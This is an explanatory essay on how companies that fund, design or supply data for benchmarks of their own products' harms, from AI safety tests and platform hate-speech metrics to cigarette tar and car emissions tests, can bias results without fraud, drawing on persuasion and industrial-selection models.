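# Conflicts of interest when companies define the benchmarks for their own harms

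## What a harm benchmark is and where a company can shape it

A harm benchmark is a repeatable measure of how much harm a product does or could do. Examples include the laboratory test behind a car's emissions figure, a social media platform's regular estimate of how much hate speech its users see, and the fixed set of dangerous requests that an AI developer tries on a chatbot before releasing it. Some of these measures now carry legal weight. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose AI models pose a systemic risk.

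The company that makes a product often also funds the measure of its harm, designs it or supplies its data. That company is the measure's sponsor, and it has a conflict of interest because it stands to gain or lose from the result. Finding out whether that conflict has affected the result requires examining the measure in detail.

### The parts of a benchmark

AI researchers usually define a benchmark as a set of test data plus a metric, which together represent some task or ability. It helps to separate a harm benchmark into six parts. For example, the designers of a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous replies to people in mental distress need a definition of harm, which settles whether a reply counts only if it encourages self-injury or also if it agrees with a delusion. They need cases, which here are the messages they send to the chatbot, and a grader (a clinician, a paid crowdworker,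 or another AI model) to judge each reply against the definition. They also need a metric, such as the percentage of replies that the grader marks as harmful, and a pass mark for the highest acceptable percentage. The sixth part is the decision about which results to publish, when, and in how much detail.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, including one for mental health. The developer of that benchmark said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm in their own field, and that producing usable labels took many training sessions, long group discussions and several rounds of annotation. Another interviewee did not see disagreement as a defect, because people differ about what is safe. Benchmarks also often lack a pass mark. One interviewee from industry complained that a bad score has no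 clear consequence, while a good one lets a company announce that its product is okay.

Publishing a benchmark lets outsiders evaluate it, but it also lets developers train their models on the test questions. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping the questions, answer key and scoring rules secret while publishing the design, meaning what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Outsiders need the design to tell whether the benchmark measures what its name implies.

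### Whether a test measures what it names

Researchers use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing in the test's name. A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives a simple example, in which a test poses a logic puzzle but also requires the answer in a complicated format. A model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong looks like a poor reasoner.

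The example comes from the press release for *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a large review of language-model benchmarks. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189 and an automated screen to 522. From those, 29 experts selected and coded 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Of these, 78.2 percent defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 percent of the definitions concerned contested ideas (the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example). About 59 percent of the benchmarks therefore had either no definition or a disputed one. Only 53.4 percent offered evidence that the test measured its target, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, a difference between two models could be due to chance.

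When a concept has several respectable definitions, a sponsor can choose the most favourable one without breaking any rule. But the review also gives reason not to assume that every weak test is biased. Its percentages pool all 445 papers, whoever paid for them, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their search misses benchmarks that industry labs release without formal peer review. On this evidence, a company benchmark with a vague definition and no error bars is fairly ordinary. For safety tests in particular, Eriksson and colleagues cite work showing that scores on many widely used benchmarks rise and fall with a model's general ability, so a developer could present a merely more capable model as a safer one.

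### Problem framing, metric and dataset scope

A sponsor's interest can enter at three places. One is problem framing, the choice of what counts as the harm and whose conduct to examine as its cause. A platform that worries about hate speech can study the people who post it or the ranking software that spreads it. Both are causes, but even a well-run study of the posters will not produce findings about the ranking software. Similarly, a test that sends a chatbot one message at a time cannot detect harm that builds up over months of conversation. Eriksson and colleagues found that AI benchmarks are widely criticised for this kind of one-time testing. A skewed framing is hard to detect because a study that was never run has no results to re-analyse.

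Dataset scope is the range of cases, languages, people, products and periods included in the data. Safety evaluations deal almost exclusively with English, according to research reviewed by Eriksson and colleagues, so a model could earn a good safety score and still behave badly in Kiswahili. Scope can also narrow for reasons that look like good practice. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, and 94 percent of them disclosed uncertainty about their labels, according to Li and colleagues. The usual remedy is to require a minimum level of agreement among graders and drop the borderline cases. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the situations in which a product's behaviour is hardest to judge.

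The metric is the number the company reports, defined by what it counts and what it divides by. The choice of metric can change the result even when the harm stays the same. For example, a platform might have one million users who each view 1,000 posts in a week, for one billion views in all. That week, users publish 40,000 hateful posts, which receive 500,000 views. The company removes 10,000 of these posts, 9,700 found by its software and 300 after user complaints. In a survey of all users, 50,000 people report that a hateful post frightened or humiliated them that week. For simplicity, the example assumes that all of these reports are accurate.

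| What the company reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of removed posts that software found | 9,700 ÷ 10,000 | 97% |
| Share of hateful posts that the company removed | 10,000 ÷ 40,000 | 25% |
| Share of all views that showed a hateful post | 500,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 | 0.05% |
| Share of users harmed in the week | 50,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 5% |

All four figures are true. Three-quarters of the hateful posts stayed up, but a reader who sees the 97 percent may think the platform catches nearly everything. That figure can also improve while things get worse. If moderators stopped acting on complaints, the 300 posts would remain online and the share would rise to 100 percent. The 0.05 percent sounds tiny, and it doesn't show how the views are spread among users. Half a million views could be one view each for half the users or a hundred each for 5,000 people, and the percentage would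 be the same. Only the last row measures how many people were harmed, which was one user in twenty in a single week.

The alarming figure is not necessarily the best one. Survey results depend on who answers and what each person calls hateful, while a share of views is calculated from a random sample using one written rule. The 97 percent figure is useful to an engineer who wants to compare the detection software with user complaints. The problem arises when a company presents a figure that measures one thing as if it measured another.

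Two of the invented values are close to real ones. Of the hate speech that Facebook removed, the company found over 97 percent before anyone reported it, according to Rosen (2021) in a company post, *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. Rosen put prevalence, the estimated share of views that are of rule-breaking content, at about 0.05 percent. Rosen conceded that the 97 percent figure "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and called prevalence the more important measure. Meta's *Prevalence* openly states that this measure assumes the impact of a violation is proportional to the number of views.

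### Degrees of involvement

Paying for a measure, designing it, supplying its data and holding a veto over publication are separate powers, and a company may have one without the others. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions for AI testing in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. Some people set the framework, including what counts as harm, which metric applies and how to analyse the results. Others contribute tasks, data or languages within a framework they did not choose. A third group controls the money, the computing power and access to the model. In a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated data in Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Across twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who designed a test without controlling its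 resources never had more than partial independence. Twelve projects is a small sample, and the outside parties were often research institutions, not the makers of the product. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that a measure is independent just because an outsider designed it.

A sponsor that designs a benchmark has direct control over its framing, metric and scope. A sponsor that supplies the data mostly affects scope, and outside researchers cannot easily see what is missing from the file they receive. A sponsor with a veto can act after the results are in. If it commissions ten honest studies and releases only the three with the lowest figures, it creates a misleading record without interfering with the methods.

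Funding is the most visible tie between a company and a benchmark, when it is disclosed. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, and the two agreed to keep the partnership quiet until OpenAI released its o3 model (Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*). FrontierMath measures ability rather than harm, so OpenAI's interest lay in a high score, but the same arrangement could exist for a safety test. By contrast, SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, discloses that developers pay for some of its work, and it refuses any funding that depends on the results. Developers see its reports in advance and may point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings.

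SecureBio's work is third-party evaluation, meaning evaluation by an outside body. In first-party evaluation, a company evaluates its own product. An outside body may still depend on the company for money, data or access. Access is a particular problem for AI because no one can test an unreleased model without the developer's consent. Evaluators who hope to test the next model may therefore feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lead the developer to refuse them access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

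### Why companies measure their own harms

Companies measure their own harms because they are often the only ones who can. A platform holds the records of who saw what. An AI developer knows which data went into a model and how many people it paid to label that data. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, conclude that only developers can report with authority on matters such as costs, infrastructure and the origin of training data.

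Companies also know where their product tends to fail, and they can change the product when a figure looks bad. The industry practitioners Li and colleagues interviewed based consequential decisions on internal tests, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for the leading AI developers, likewise describes a process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and safeguards, and outsiders confirm or supplement their work.

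Companies' public reporting is patchier. Reuel and colleagues rated 186 reports that developers issued with their models, and 248 later sources, for how much detail they gave on seven social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental harm. On a scale from 0 to 3, first-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap comes from the method. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each impact, so those studies nearly always covered it, whereas a developer's report scored zero on any impact it left out. The scale also rates detail rather than quality, so a poor evaluation can score well.

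### Three questions for each case

Medicine has thought about conflicts of interest for longer than the technology industry has, and the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* treats a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence. The conflict exists whether or not anyone is influenced, so it does not prove bias. Showing that a company has shifted a measure in its own favour requires answering three questions.

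Contracts, study protocols and statements of who did what are the natural evidence for whether a sponsor chose how to define or measure a harm. Funding alone does not show this, because a company may pay for a study that uses a metric an academic chose years earlier, or may take its definition from a regulator. The company may also have picked the academic because of the metric, a source of bias that philosophers of science call industrial selection.

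One test of a company's benchmark is whether a reasonable alternative, meaning one that a specialist with no stake in the result could defend, would have given a worse figure. On the invented platform it would have, though 5 percent of users and 0.05 percent of views are shares of different things, so the larger number alone proves little. The choice matters most when it changes a verdict, so that a product passes instead of failing or a trend points down instead of up. If every reasonable alternative gives the same verdict, the conflict of interest did not affect it, whatever the sponsor's motives were.

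By far the hardest question to answer is whether there is evidence that a company's interests, rather than cost, privacy or convenience, explain its choice. A platform may skip user surveys because they are expensive, leave out private messages because reading them would be intrusive, and test in English because its graders work in English. The National Academies doubt that outsiders can usually infer motives. Many research decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on each side, and people may respond to an interest without being aware of it. The Academies therefore advise basing rules on circumstances rather than motives. That is sensible for rules, which have to work before any damage occurs, but accusing a company of having acted on its interests requires more evidence, such as an internal document or a measure the company dropped once the results turned bad.

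Reuel and colleagues' study contains a small example of each kind. Developers used to report the environmental impact of their models fairly consistently, but such reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Inability is a poor explanation for the drop, since they had already shown they could report it. One person at a for-profit developer told the researchers that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad", which is evidence of motive, though it is a single anonymous remark about the industry in general. Developers also report almost nothing about privacy or the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Reuel and colleagues attribute much of this to a lack of reliable methods for measuring either one.

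## Formal models of biased testing without fraud

A company can get a measure that understates its product's harm without anyone faking data or lying about results. Economists and philosophers of science have built mathematical models of several ways this can happen. The company may design a lenient test, fund researchers whose methods already favor it, or share only the honest studies whose results it likes. These practices leave different traces, so the models help show what evidence to look for in a real case.

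### Test design as persuasion

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow model someone who wants to influence a decision and can choose what information the decision-maker receives. Their main example is a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the findings to a judge. The same model applies to a company that chooses a safety test and must report the result to a regulator.

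Suppose 1,000 products await approval. Everyone knows that 300 are safe, but no one knows which. The regulator approves a product if it is at least 50 percent likely to be safe. Without a test, each product is only 30 percent likely to be safe, so the regulator rejects them all. A perfect test would pass only the 300 safe products, so the regulator would approve 30 percent.

The company can get more products approved with a less accurate test. It designs one that passes every safe product and also 300 of the 700 unsafe ones. Half of the 600 products that pass are safe, so a product that passes has a 50 percent chance of being safe, which is just enough for approval. The approval rate doubles to 60 percent.

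| Test | Products approved | Unsafe products approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Perfect | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Lenient | 600 | 300 | 700 |

The regulator knows how lenient the test is and why the company chose it, and it correctly applies Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence). Even so, it makes 700 correct decisions with the lenient test, the same number as with no test, so all the benefit of testing goes to the company.

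If the test passed even one more unsafe product, a product that passed would have slightly less than a 50 percent chance of being safe, and the regulator would reject everything. The company also gains nothing by failing a safe product. Its best test therefore fails only unsafe products, and a pass makes safety just likely enough for the regulator to approve.

The model predicts that the test will pass many unsafe products and fail hardly any safe ones, whereas a merely crude test would make both kinds of error. Researchers can check this if someone later measures the true harm. The model also predicts that a company will prefer not to test a product that the regulator already considers safe enough to approve, because a test can only hurt the company.

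The model requires the company to commit to a test before it knows the result, and the regulator to be able to see how the test works. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider this realistic for clinical trials, which researchers have to register in advance. The basic example also assumes that the regulator cannot order its own test. This is a big assumption, because a regulator who is indifferent between approving and rejecting every passing product would gain from even a little extra information. Spot checks on products that passed would therefore be very useful, and the company would have to account for them when designing its test.

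The result also depends on the pass mark. In another of the paper's examples, a politician sets a policy on a scale from 0 to 1, and a lobby group decides what study to commission. The group's ideal policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and an extreme one. The group does best to commission a study that reveals everything if the socially best policy has more than half of the weight, and to commission nothing if it has less. A slanted study never beats both options. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that this is hard to reconcile with the evidence that industry-funded studies often favour industry. They suggest that the audience in those cases may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards, or that the real payoffs differ from those in the example.

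In practice a regulator may not see everything that went into a test. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) models a researcher who uses private information to manipulate a randomised trial. The researcher might choose subjects who will respond well to the treatment, assign the treatment based on how subjects would fare without it, or report only some of the outcomes. When accepting the treatment has a large enough downside, the evaluator loses from the handpicked sample and the selective reporting but gains from the skewed assignment, even though it is hidden.

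In a paper also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Degan, Li and Xie (2019) tested the handpicked-sample version in a laboratory experiment. Participants playing the researcher behaved as the theory predicted, while those playing the evaluator departed from it significantly. The theory predicts that being able to manipulate the sample will sometimes hurt the researcher, but in the experiment it always helped. This suggests that a model with a perfectly rational regulator may understate how much a company can gain from manipulating the sample.

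### Industrial selection

Holman and Bruner argued in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) that instead of designing the test itself, a company can fund researchers who already use a favourable method, without influencing what any of them thinks.

Their historical case is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, and around 1980 cardiologists disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and cost far less. Drug companies funded the quicker method. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published prolifically and chaired an industry conference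 on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs. He had held the same views before he took the money. The heartbeat measure gradually became the default, even for researchers with no company funding. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs increased deaths. Estimates of how many people they killed range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

The model simplifies this to a community of 20 researchers choosing between a drug and no treatment. Giving no treatment is the better option, with a success rate of 50 percent against 45 percent for the drug. But the researchers' methods differ, so one may see the drug succeed 49 percent of the time and another only 41 percent. In each round, researchers run trials of whichever option they currently think is better. They then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they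 are in contact with. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field. Newcomers are more likely to copy researchers who run more trials.

The company looks for researchers whose methods make the drug seem more successful than it is by some margin, such as three percentage points, and pays them to run more trials. It never asks anyone to change a method or a result. The extra trials immediately increase these researchers' share of the evidence that everyone else learns from, and over time they make newcomers more likely to adopt the favourable methods. For example, suppose 19 researchers remain after one leaves, each running 75 trials a round, and four of them use a favourable method. A newcomer has a 21 percent chance of copying one of the four. If the company pays for 100 extra trials for each of the four, the chance rises to 38 percent.

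In the simulations, even modest company funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts reduced the chance further. Even without company money, the community did worse as its methods became more varied, so a mistaken consensus is not always evidence of a sponsor's influence. If all the researchers used the same method, funding had no effect because the company could not select among them by method.

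A public funder that backed the most productive researchers made the problem worse, because companies had already raised the output of the researchers they funded. The community did much better if the public funder ignored company-sponsored work when judging productivity. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, point out that this remedy requires accurate information about who paid for what, and that disclosure is often poor.

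They also criticise the original model for assuming that the company knows each researcher's bias in advance, which no one could. In their own version, the company has to learn from results which researchers suit it. The company still disrupted the scientific consensus, and did so more easily when methods were more varied. Adding a funder that gave out money at random seemed to counteract the effect.

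Evidence from medicine is consistent with industrial selection. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto report that, in reviews pooling many clinical studies, industry-sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than independent ones do, even though their methods score at least as well on standard quality checks. That rules out sloppy work as the main explanation, but leaving unfavourable results unpublished or choosing a convenient comparison drug would produce the same pattern.

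The order of events is a better test for industrial selection. If it is at work, researchers should have used the favourable method before they received company money, and those who abandon the method should lose their funding, as Winkle did. The method should also spread to researchers who never take company money. After it does, comparing funded with unfunded studies will understate the company's influence, because both groups will be using the same method.

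### Selective sharing

A company can also influence opinion without paying for any research. In 1954 a committee set up by US tobacco companies sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that highlighted research favourable to smoking. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this practice and calls it selective sharing. Scientists in the model run honest experiments and tell one another the results. Policymakers run no experiments and hear directly from only some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and sends policymakers only those that support the wrong conclusion.

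Suppose that a platform's current safeguard succeeds in 50 percent of cases and a more expensive one in 55 percent. One hundred university teams each test the more expensive safeguard on ten cases. By chance, about 26 teams will see it succeed fewer than five times, about 23 will see exactly five successes, and the rest will see six or more. Together, the results give roughly the right answer, 55 percent. But the company doesn't want to pay for the new safeguard, so it sends a legislator only the 26 unfavourable studies, in which the safeguard succeeded about 35 percent of the time.

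Reading other studies would help the legislator, but it would take about 80 of the 100 to outweigh the company's selection. The company's 26 studies contain about 78 more failures than successes, while an average study from the full hundred contains one more success than failure. This estimate assumes that the legislator counts a study twice if it arrives from both sources. Weatherall and colleagues also ran their simulations without double counting, and the overall pattern was similar, though the propagandist had less influence.

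In many of the simulations, the scientists reached the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. This happened most easily when the true difference and the studies were both small. If each team in the example tested 100 cases, only about 13 percent of the studies would point the wrong way, and with 1,000 cases fewer than one in a thousand would. Recruiting more scientists does not necessarily help, because a policymaker who only has time to listen to five still listens to five, while the company has more results to choose from.

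A company may also run its own studies and publish only those that suit it. In the model, its best strategy is to make each study as small as possible. With the resources to test 1,000 cases, it could run one large study, which would almost certainly favour the better safeguard. Or it could run 1,000 studies of one case each, of which about 450 would be failures. If it published only those, the safeguard would appear never to work. No journal would print a one-case study, but a milder version of the strategy also succeeds. Sharing other people's work is still often more effective, because it costs little and the studies come from scientists with no ties to the company.

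Selective sharing should be fairly easy to detect, since anyone can compare the studies a company cites with all the published studies on the question. The company's list should lean towards small studies with favourable results. Selective publication is harder to check because doing so requires a record of the studies the company started.

The model's weak point is that its policymakers update correctly on each study but ignore who picked it. A legislator who knew that the company had chosen 26 studies out of 100 would learn very little from them. Weatherall and colleagues accept that policymakers might be able to adjust for this, but warn that some sensible-looking rules for handling unreliable sources lead to lasting polarisation.

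Companies can also share accurate research about a different cause of the harm. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn 2025) analyses this practice, which is the deliberate use of what the previous section called problem framing. For instance, tobacco companies supported a respected researcher who showed that asbestos causes lung cancer, and the finding helped draw attention away from cigarettes. Any evidence of bias lies in the company's choice of which questions to fund.

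### The same practices in technology research

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies are even better placed to influence science than tobacco companies were. They control the data that outsiders need and analyse it every day to run their products, so they are likely to discover harms early and can keep the findings to themselves.

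A company's simplest option is to bury internal research. Company scientists usually work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Former and current Meta employees have accused the company of deleting evidence about risks to children, and Meta has replied that any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy. A company may also publish selectively. Facebook researchers reported that hate speech fell after the platform banned several important accounts at once, but hate speech was also falling on other platforms at the time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed, though they think some measures probably did. That is a reasonable guess, but journals also prefer positive results, so the absence of published failures is weak evidence about Facebook in particular.

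Design bias means choosing, among defensible study designs, the one most likely to give the desired result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of a Twitter study of Birdwatch, a system that lets users attach corrective notes to misleading posts. The study measured how far engagement fell after a note appeared. Suppose a post would get 1,000 shares without a note, and a note arrives after 800 shares and halves the remaining 200. The note cut sharing by 50 percent after it appeared, but by only 10 percent over the life of the post. The 50 percent figure is useful for judging whether people respond to notes, and the 10 percent figure for judging whether notes stop misinformation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also object that Meta's researchers used looser statistical thresholds for benefits than for harms.

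Scientists often guard against this kind of choice by preregistering a study, which means publishing the design before collecting the data. But a platform can try out designs privately on its own users and preregister the one that gave the result it wanted. Unlike the regulator in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, outsiders then see the chosen design without knowing which designs the company rejected.

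Bak-Coleman and colleagues treat selective funding much as Holman and Bruner do, and add that access to data can work the same way. Researchers whom a platform chooses to work with get larger datasets, better publications and eventually influence over what journals accept, while others may get very little. X told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Platforms' terms often require researchers to delete any post that the platform has since removed, which protects users' privacy but also makes harmful content look rarer than it was. Even an approved project may lack the crucial data. In a current study of teenagers, for example, Meta will not reveal what content the participants saw.

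The article supports its argument with examples and does not measure how often each practice occurs. It is not independent support for the selective-sharing model, since Cailin O'Connor is an author of both. Most of the practices also have ordinary explanations that an outsider would find hard to rule out.

| Practice | What outsiders might see | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Burying research | Leaked studies that the company never published | The findings were too weak or too private to release |
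| Selective publishing | Almost no published failures | Journals prefer positive results |
| Design bias | Another reasonable design gives a worse figure | The chosen design was cheaper or more familiar |
| Selective funding | Grants go to people whose earlier work suited the company | The company hired experts in methods it already used |
| Restricting access | Independent studies dwindle after a platform closes its data | The platform was protecting its users' privacy |

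A model can show that a practice would work under certain assumptions, but not that any company adopted it. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their simulations, which cannot establish that selective sharing delayed action on smoking. They base that claim on the work of historians who studied the tobacco industry's internal documents.

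## Cigarette and car emissions tests compared with real use

Outsiders can check cigarette and car tests by measuring what comes out of the product, which most harm benchmarks don't allow. For decades, official laboratory tests in both industries produced reassuring figures that were considerably lower than what smokers inhaled and cars emitted.

### The smoking machine

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, adopted a standard machine test for cigarettes in the 1960s. Pillsbury (1996) describes the procedure in *Review of the Federal Trade Commission Method for Determining Cigarette Tar and Nicotine Yield*. The machine draws a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until 23 millimetres of the cigarette remain, or stops slightly earlier if the filter wrapping is long. A pad catches the smoke particles, and the laboratory weighs them and subtracts the water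 and nicotine to get the amount of tar. The official rating is an average over 100 cigarettes.

It is unclear how much the industry influenced these settings. The FTC took them from a 1964 paper by C. L. Ogg, a government chemist. Ogg told Pillsbury that he had watched people smoke, sometimes with a stopwatch, and concluded that there was no average smoker, so he chose values that seemed reasonable. But researchers at the American Tobacco Company had published the same puff size, duration and interval in 1936. The researchers called their rate "arbitrarily selected", according to the National Cancer Institute's *Foreword* (1996) to a report on the test. Ogg may have borrowed the company's numbers, but nothing in Pillsbury's account shows that he did. The company could hardly have chosen them to make filter cigarettes look better, because filter cigarettes were still under 1 percent of the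 US market in 1950.

The FTC knew that the machine did not smoke like a person. *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission*, a history by FTC staff member Peeler, explains that the agency wanted to let smokers compare brands. Manufacturers had advertised tar figures from incompatible tests in the 1950s, and in 1960 they agreed to stop advertising tar and nicotine figures. With a single test, the FTC could let them resume advertising these figures, which would now be comparable. Health officials also believed at the time that less tar meant less harm.

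While the test stayed the same, manufacturers began putting tiny ventilation holes around the filter, which let in air that diluted the smoke in each puff. The holes stayed open on the machine, but smokers often covered them with their fingers or lips. Smokers of brands with low machine ratings also took bigger or more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they needed, a behavior researchers call compensation. The sales-weighted average tar rating of US cigarettes fell from 35 milligrams in the early 1950s to about 12 in the 1990s. Some of the early fall was real, because filter cigarettes contained less tobacco.

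In *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023), the Dutch public health institute RIVM measured how much the holes and the gentle puffing affect test results. It tested all filter cigarettes sold in the Netherlands with a World Health Organization method that blocks the holes and takes larger, more frequent puffs. It compared the results with the figures manufacturers had submitted under the legally required ISO method, which is closely related to the FTC test.

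| Brand | Tar, official method | Tar, WHO Intense method |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Prime | 1 mg | 17 mg |
| Marlboro Gold | 8 mg | 22 mg |
| Marlboro Red | 10 mg | 28 mg |

According to the official figures, a smoker who switches from Marlboro Red to Marlboro Prime cuts their tar intake by 90 percent. Under the stricter test, the cut is about 40 percent, and it may be smaller for a smoker who compensates. No brand met the European limit of 10 milligrams of tar under the stricter test, even after RIVM allowed for measurement error.

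The 17 milligrams measured for Marlboro Prime may not be the true figure, because the WHO method also uses a machine with fixed settings, and some smokers leave some of the ventilation holes open. Legislators might also have chosen a limit other than 10 milligrams if their test had given higher readings. The stronger evidence comes from smokers' bodies, where traces of nicotine differ far less between brands than the printed ratings do.

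### Forty-two years to withdraw a test

In 1981 the FTC rated Brown & Williamson's Barclay cigarette at 1 milligram of tar. Rival companies complained that its filter had air channels that stayed open on the testing machine but collapsed between a smoker's lips. The FTC agreed, revoked the rating and estimated the real figure at 3 to 7 milligrams. Brown & Williamson kept advertising Barclay as a 1-milligram cigarette and argued in court that the FTC's system was deceptive because all low ratings were unreliable. The court rejected the argument because the system was meant only to compare cigarettes smoked in the same way.

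In April 1983, before the court ruled, the FTC also asked for comments on whether to change the test to account for compensation. Health charities wanted research into how people really smoked, while Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and American Brands replied that compensation was irrelevant to the test. Peeler recounts that the FTC found no consensus on a better method and kept the old one. In 1987 it closed its own laboratory, mainly because of the cost, and a laboratory run by the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation, took over most of the testing. Pillsbury made unannounced inspections there for the FTC. The inspections were a reasonable safeguard against false readings, but even accurate readings from this test were misleading.

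In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the cigarette companies had recognised internally that low-tar cigarettes were no less harmful, and had not told the regulator all they knew about compensation. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, she also ruled that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market.

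In November 2008 the FTC withdrew its 1966 guidance, which had let companies advertise ratings from the test. The main reason, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2008), was that smokers were likely to believe they would get proportionately less tar from a lower-rated cigarette. All four major US manufacturers objected, arguing that a single standard was better than none and that the FTC should wait for a replacement. Lorillard Tobacco Company (2008) also wanted solid evidence that the figures misled consumers. Philip Morris warned that companies would again make incompatible claims, a fair concern because they had done so in the 1950s. But the FTC had been seeking expert advice on the test since 1994 and could not tell when scientists would agree on a new one.

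The FTC withdrew the guidance 42 years after issuing it and 27 years after the US Surgeon General warned, in 1981, that the test could seriously underestimate what smokers inhaled. The companies' silence was only part of the reason for the delay. The FTC also lacked the scientific expertise to design a replacement, and when it proposed changes in 1997, both public health agencies and manufacturers asked it to wait, for different reasons.

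Once a measure is part of a law, evidence that it is wrong may not be enough to replace it. European law, for example, still uses the ISO method. In 2018 a Dutch anti-smoking foundation asked the national regulator to check cigarettes with a test that accounted for blocked holes. A Rotterdam court agreed that the ISO method did not take enough account of them. But the EU's highest court held that the foundation could not rely on any method except the one in the legislation (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). In October 2026 the Dutch appeal court made a final ruling that the regulator need not use a stricter method (Nieuws.nl, *College wijst strengere meetmethode sjoemelsigaretten af*, 2026).

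### The European driving cycle

Until 2017, the official carbon dioxide figures for new car models in Europe came from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. The car ran on rollers with the air conditioning off for just under 20 minutes, covering 11 kilometres at an average of about 34 kilometres an hour. It accelerated gently, stood still for about a quarter of the time and reached 120 kilometres an hour only briefly. The city part of the cycle dated from around 1970. Governments adopted the test through a United Nations body in Geneva, where carmakers' associations take part in the technical working groups but do not vote.

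The rules also let carmakers prepare for the test in ways that gave them small advantages, which added up. The rollers have to imitate the resistance of air and tyres, which the maker measured beforehand on a track. It could pick a very smooth track, pump up the tyres and leave off optional equipment. In the laboratory it could start with a fully charged battery, so the engine did less work recharging it. It could then declare a figure up to 4 percent below the measured one.

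The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared the official figures with fuel records from drivers, leasing companies and motoring magazines in a series of reports called *From Laboratory to Road*. Real emissions from new cars were about 9 percent above the official figure in 2001, 42 percent above it in 2016 and 39 percent above it in 2017. The official average for new cars in Europe fell 31 percent between 2001 and 2016, from about 170 grams per kilometre to 118. Adding the gap to each figure gives a fall of only 9 percent, from 185 grams to 168.

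Some of the growth in the gap probably came from technology. For example, a system that switches off the engine when the car stops saves more fuel in the test than on the road, because the car stands still for so much of the test. Much of the rest came from makers learning to use the test's flexibilities as governments tied car taxes to official emissions and the EU introduced binding targets. The unrealistic driving cycle doesn't explain the growth, because the cycle stayed the same. Drivers who log their fuel may not be typical, but that wouldn't explain why the gap grew so much.

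There is unusually good evidence that carmakers' interests affected the figures. The EU planned to base its targets for the years after 2020 on results from a new test, so for a while carmakers stood to benefit from high emissions results, which would make the later targets easier to meet. In 2018 the European Commission reported that carmakers were declaring figures on the new test that averaged 4.5 percent above their own measurements. It also found that some had tested cars with a depleted battery or with the engine's stop-start system turned off. Cost or habit can't easily explain why test preparation that had previously lowered results now raised them. The EU responded by basing the targets on measured values.

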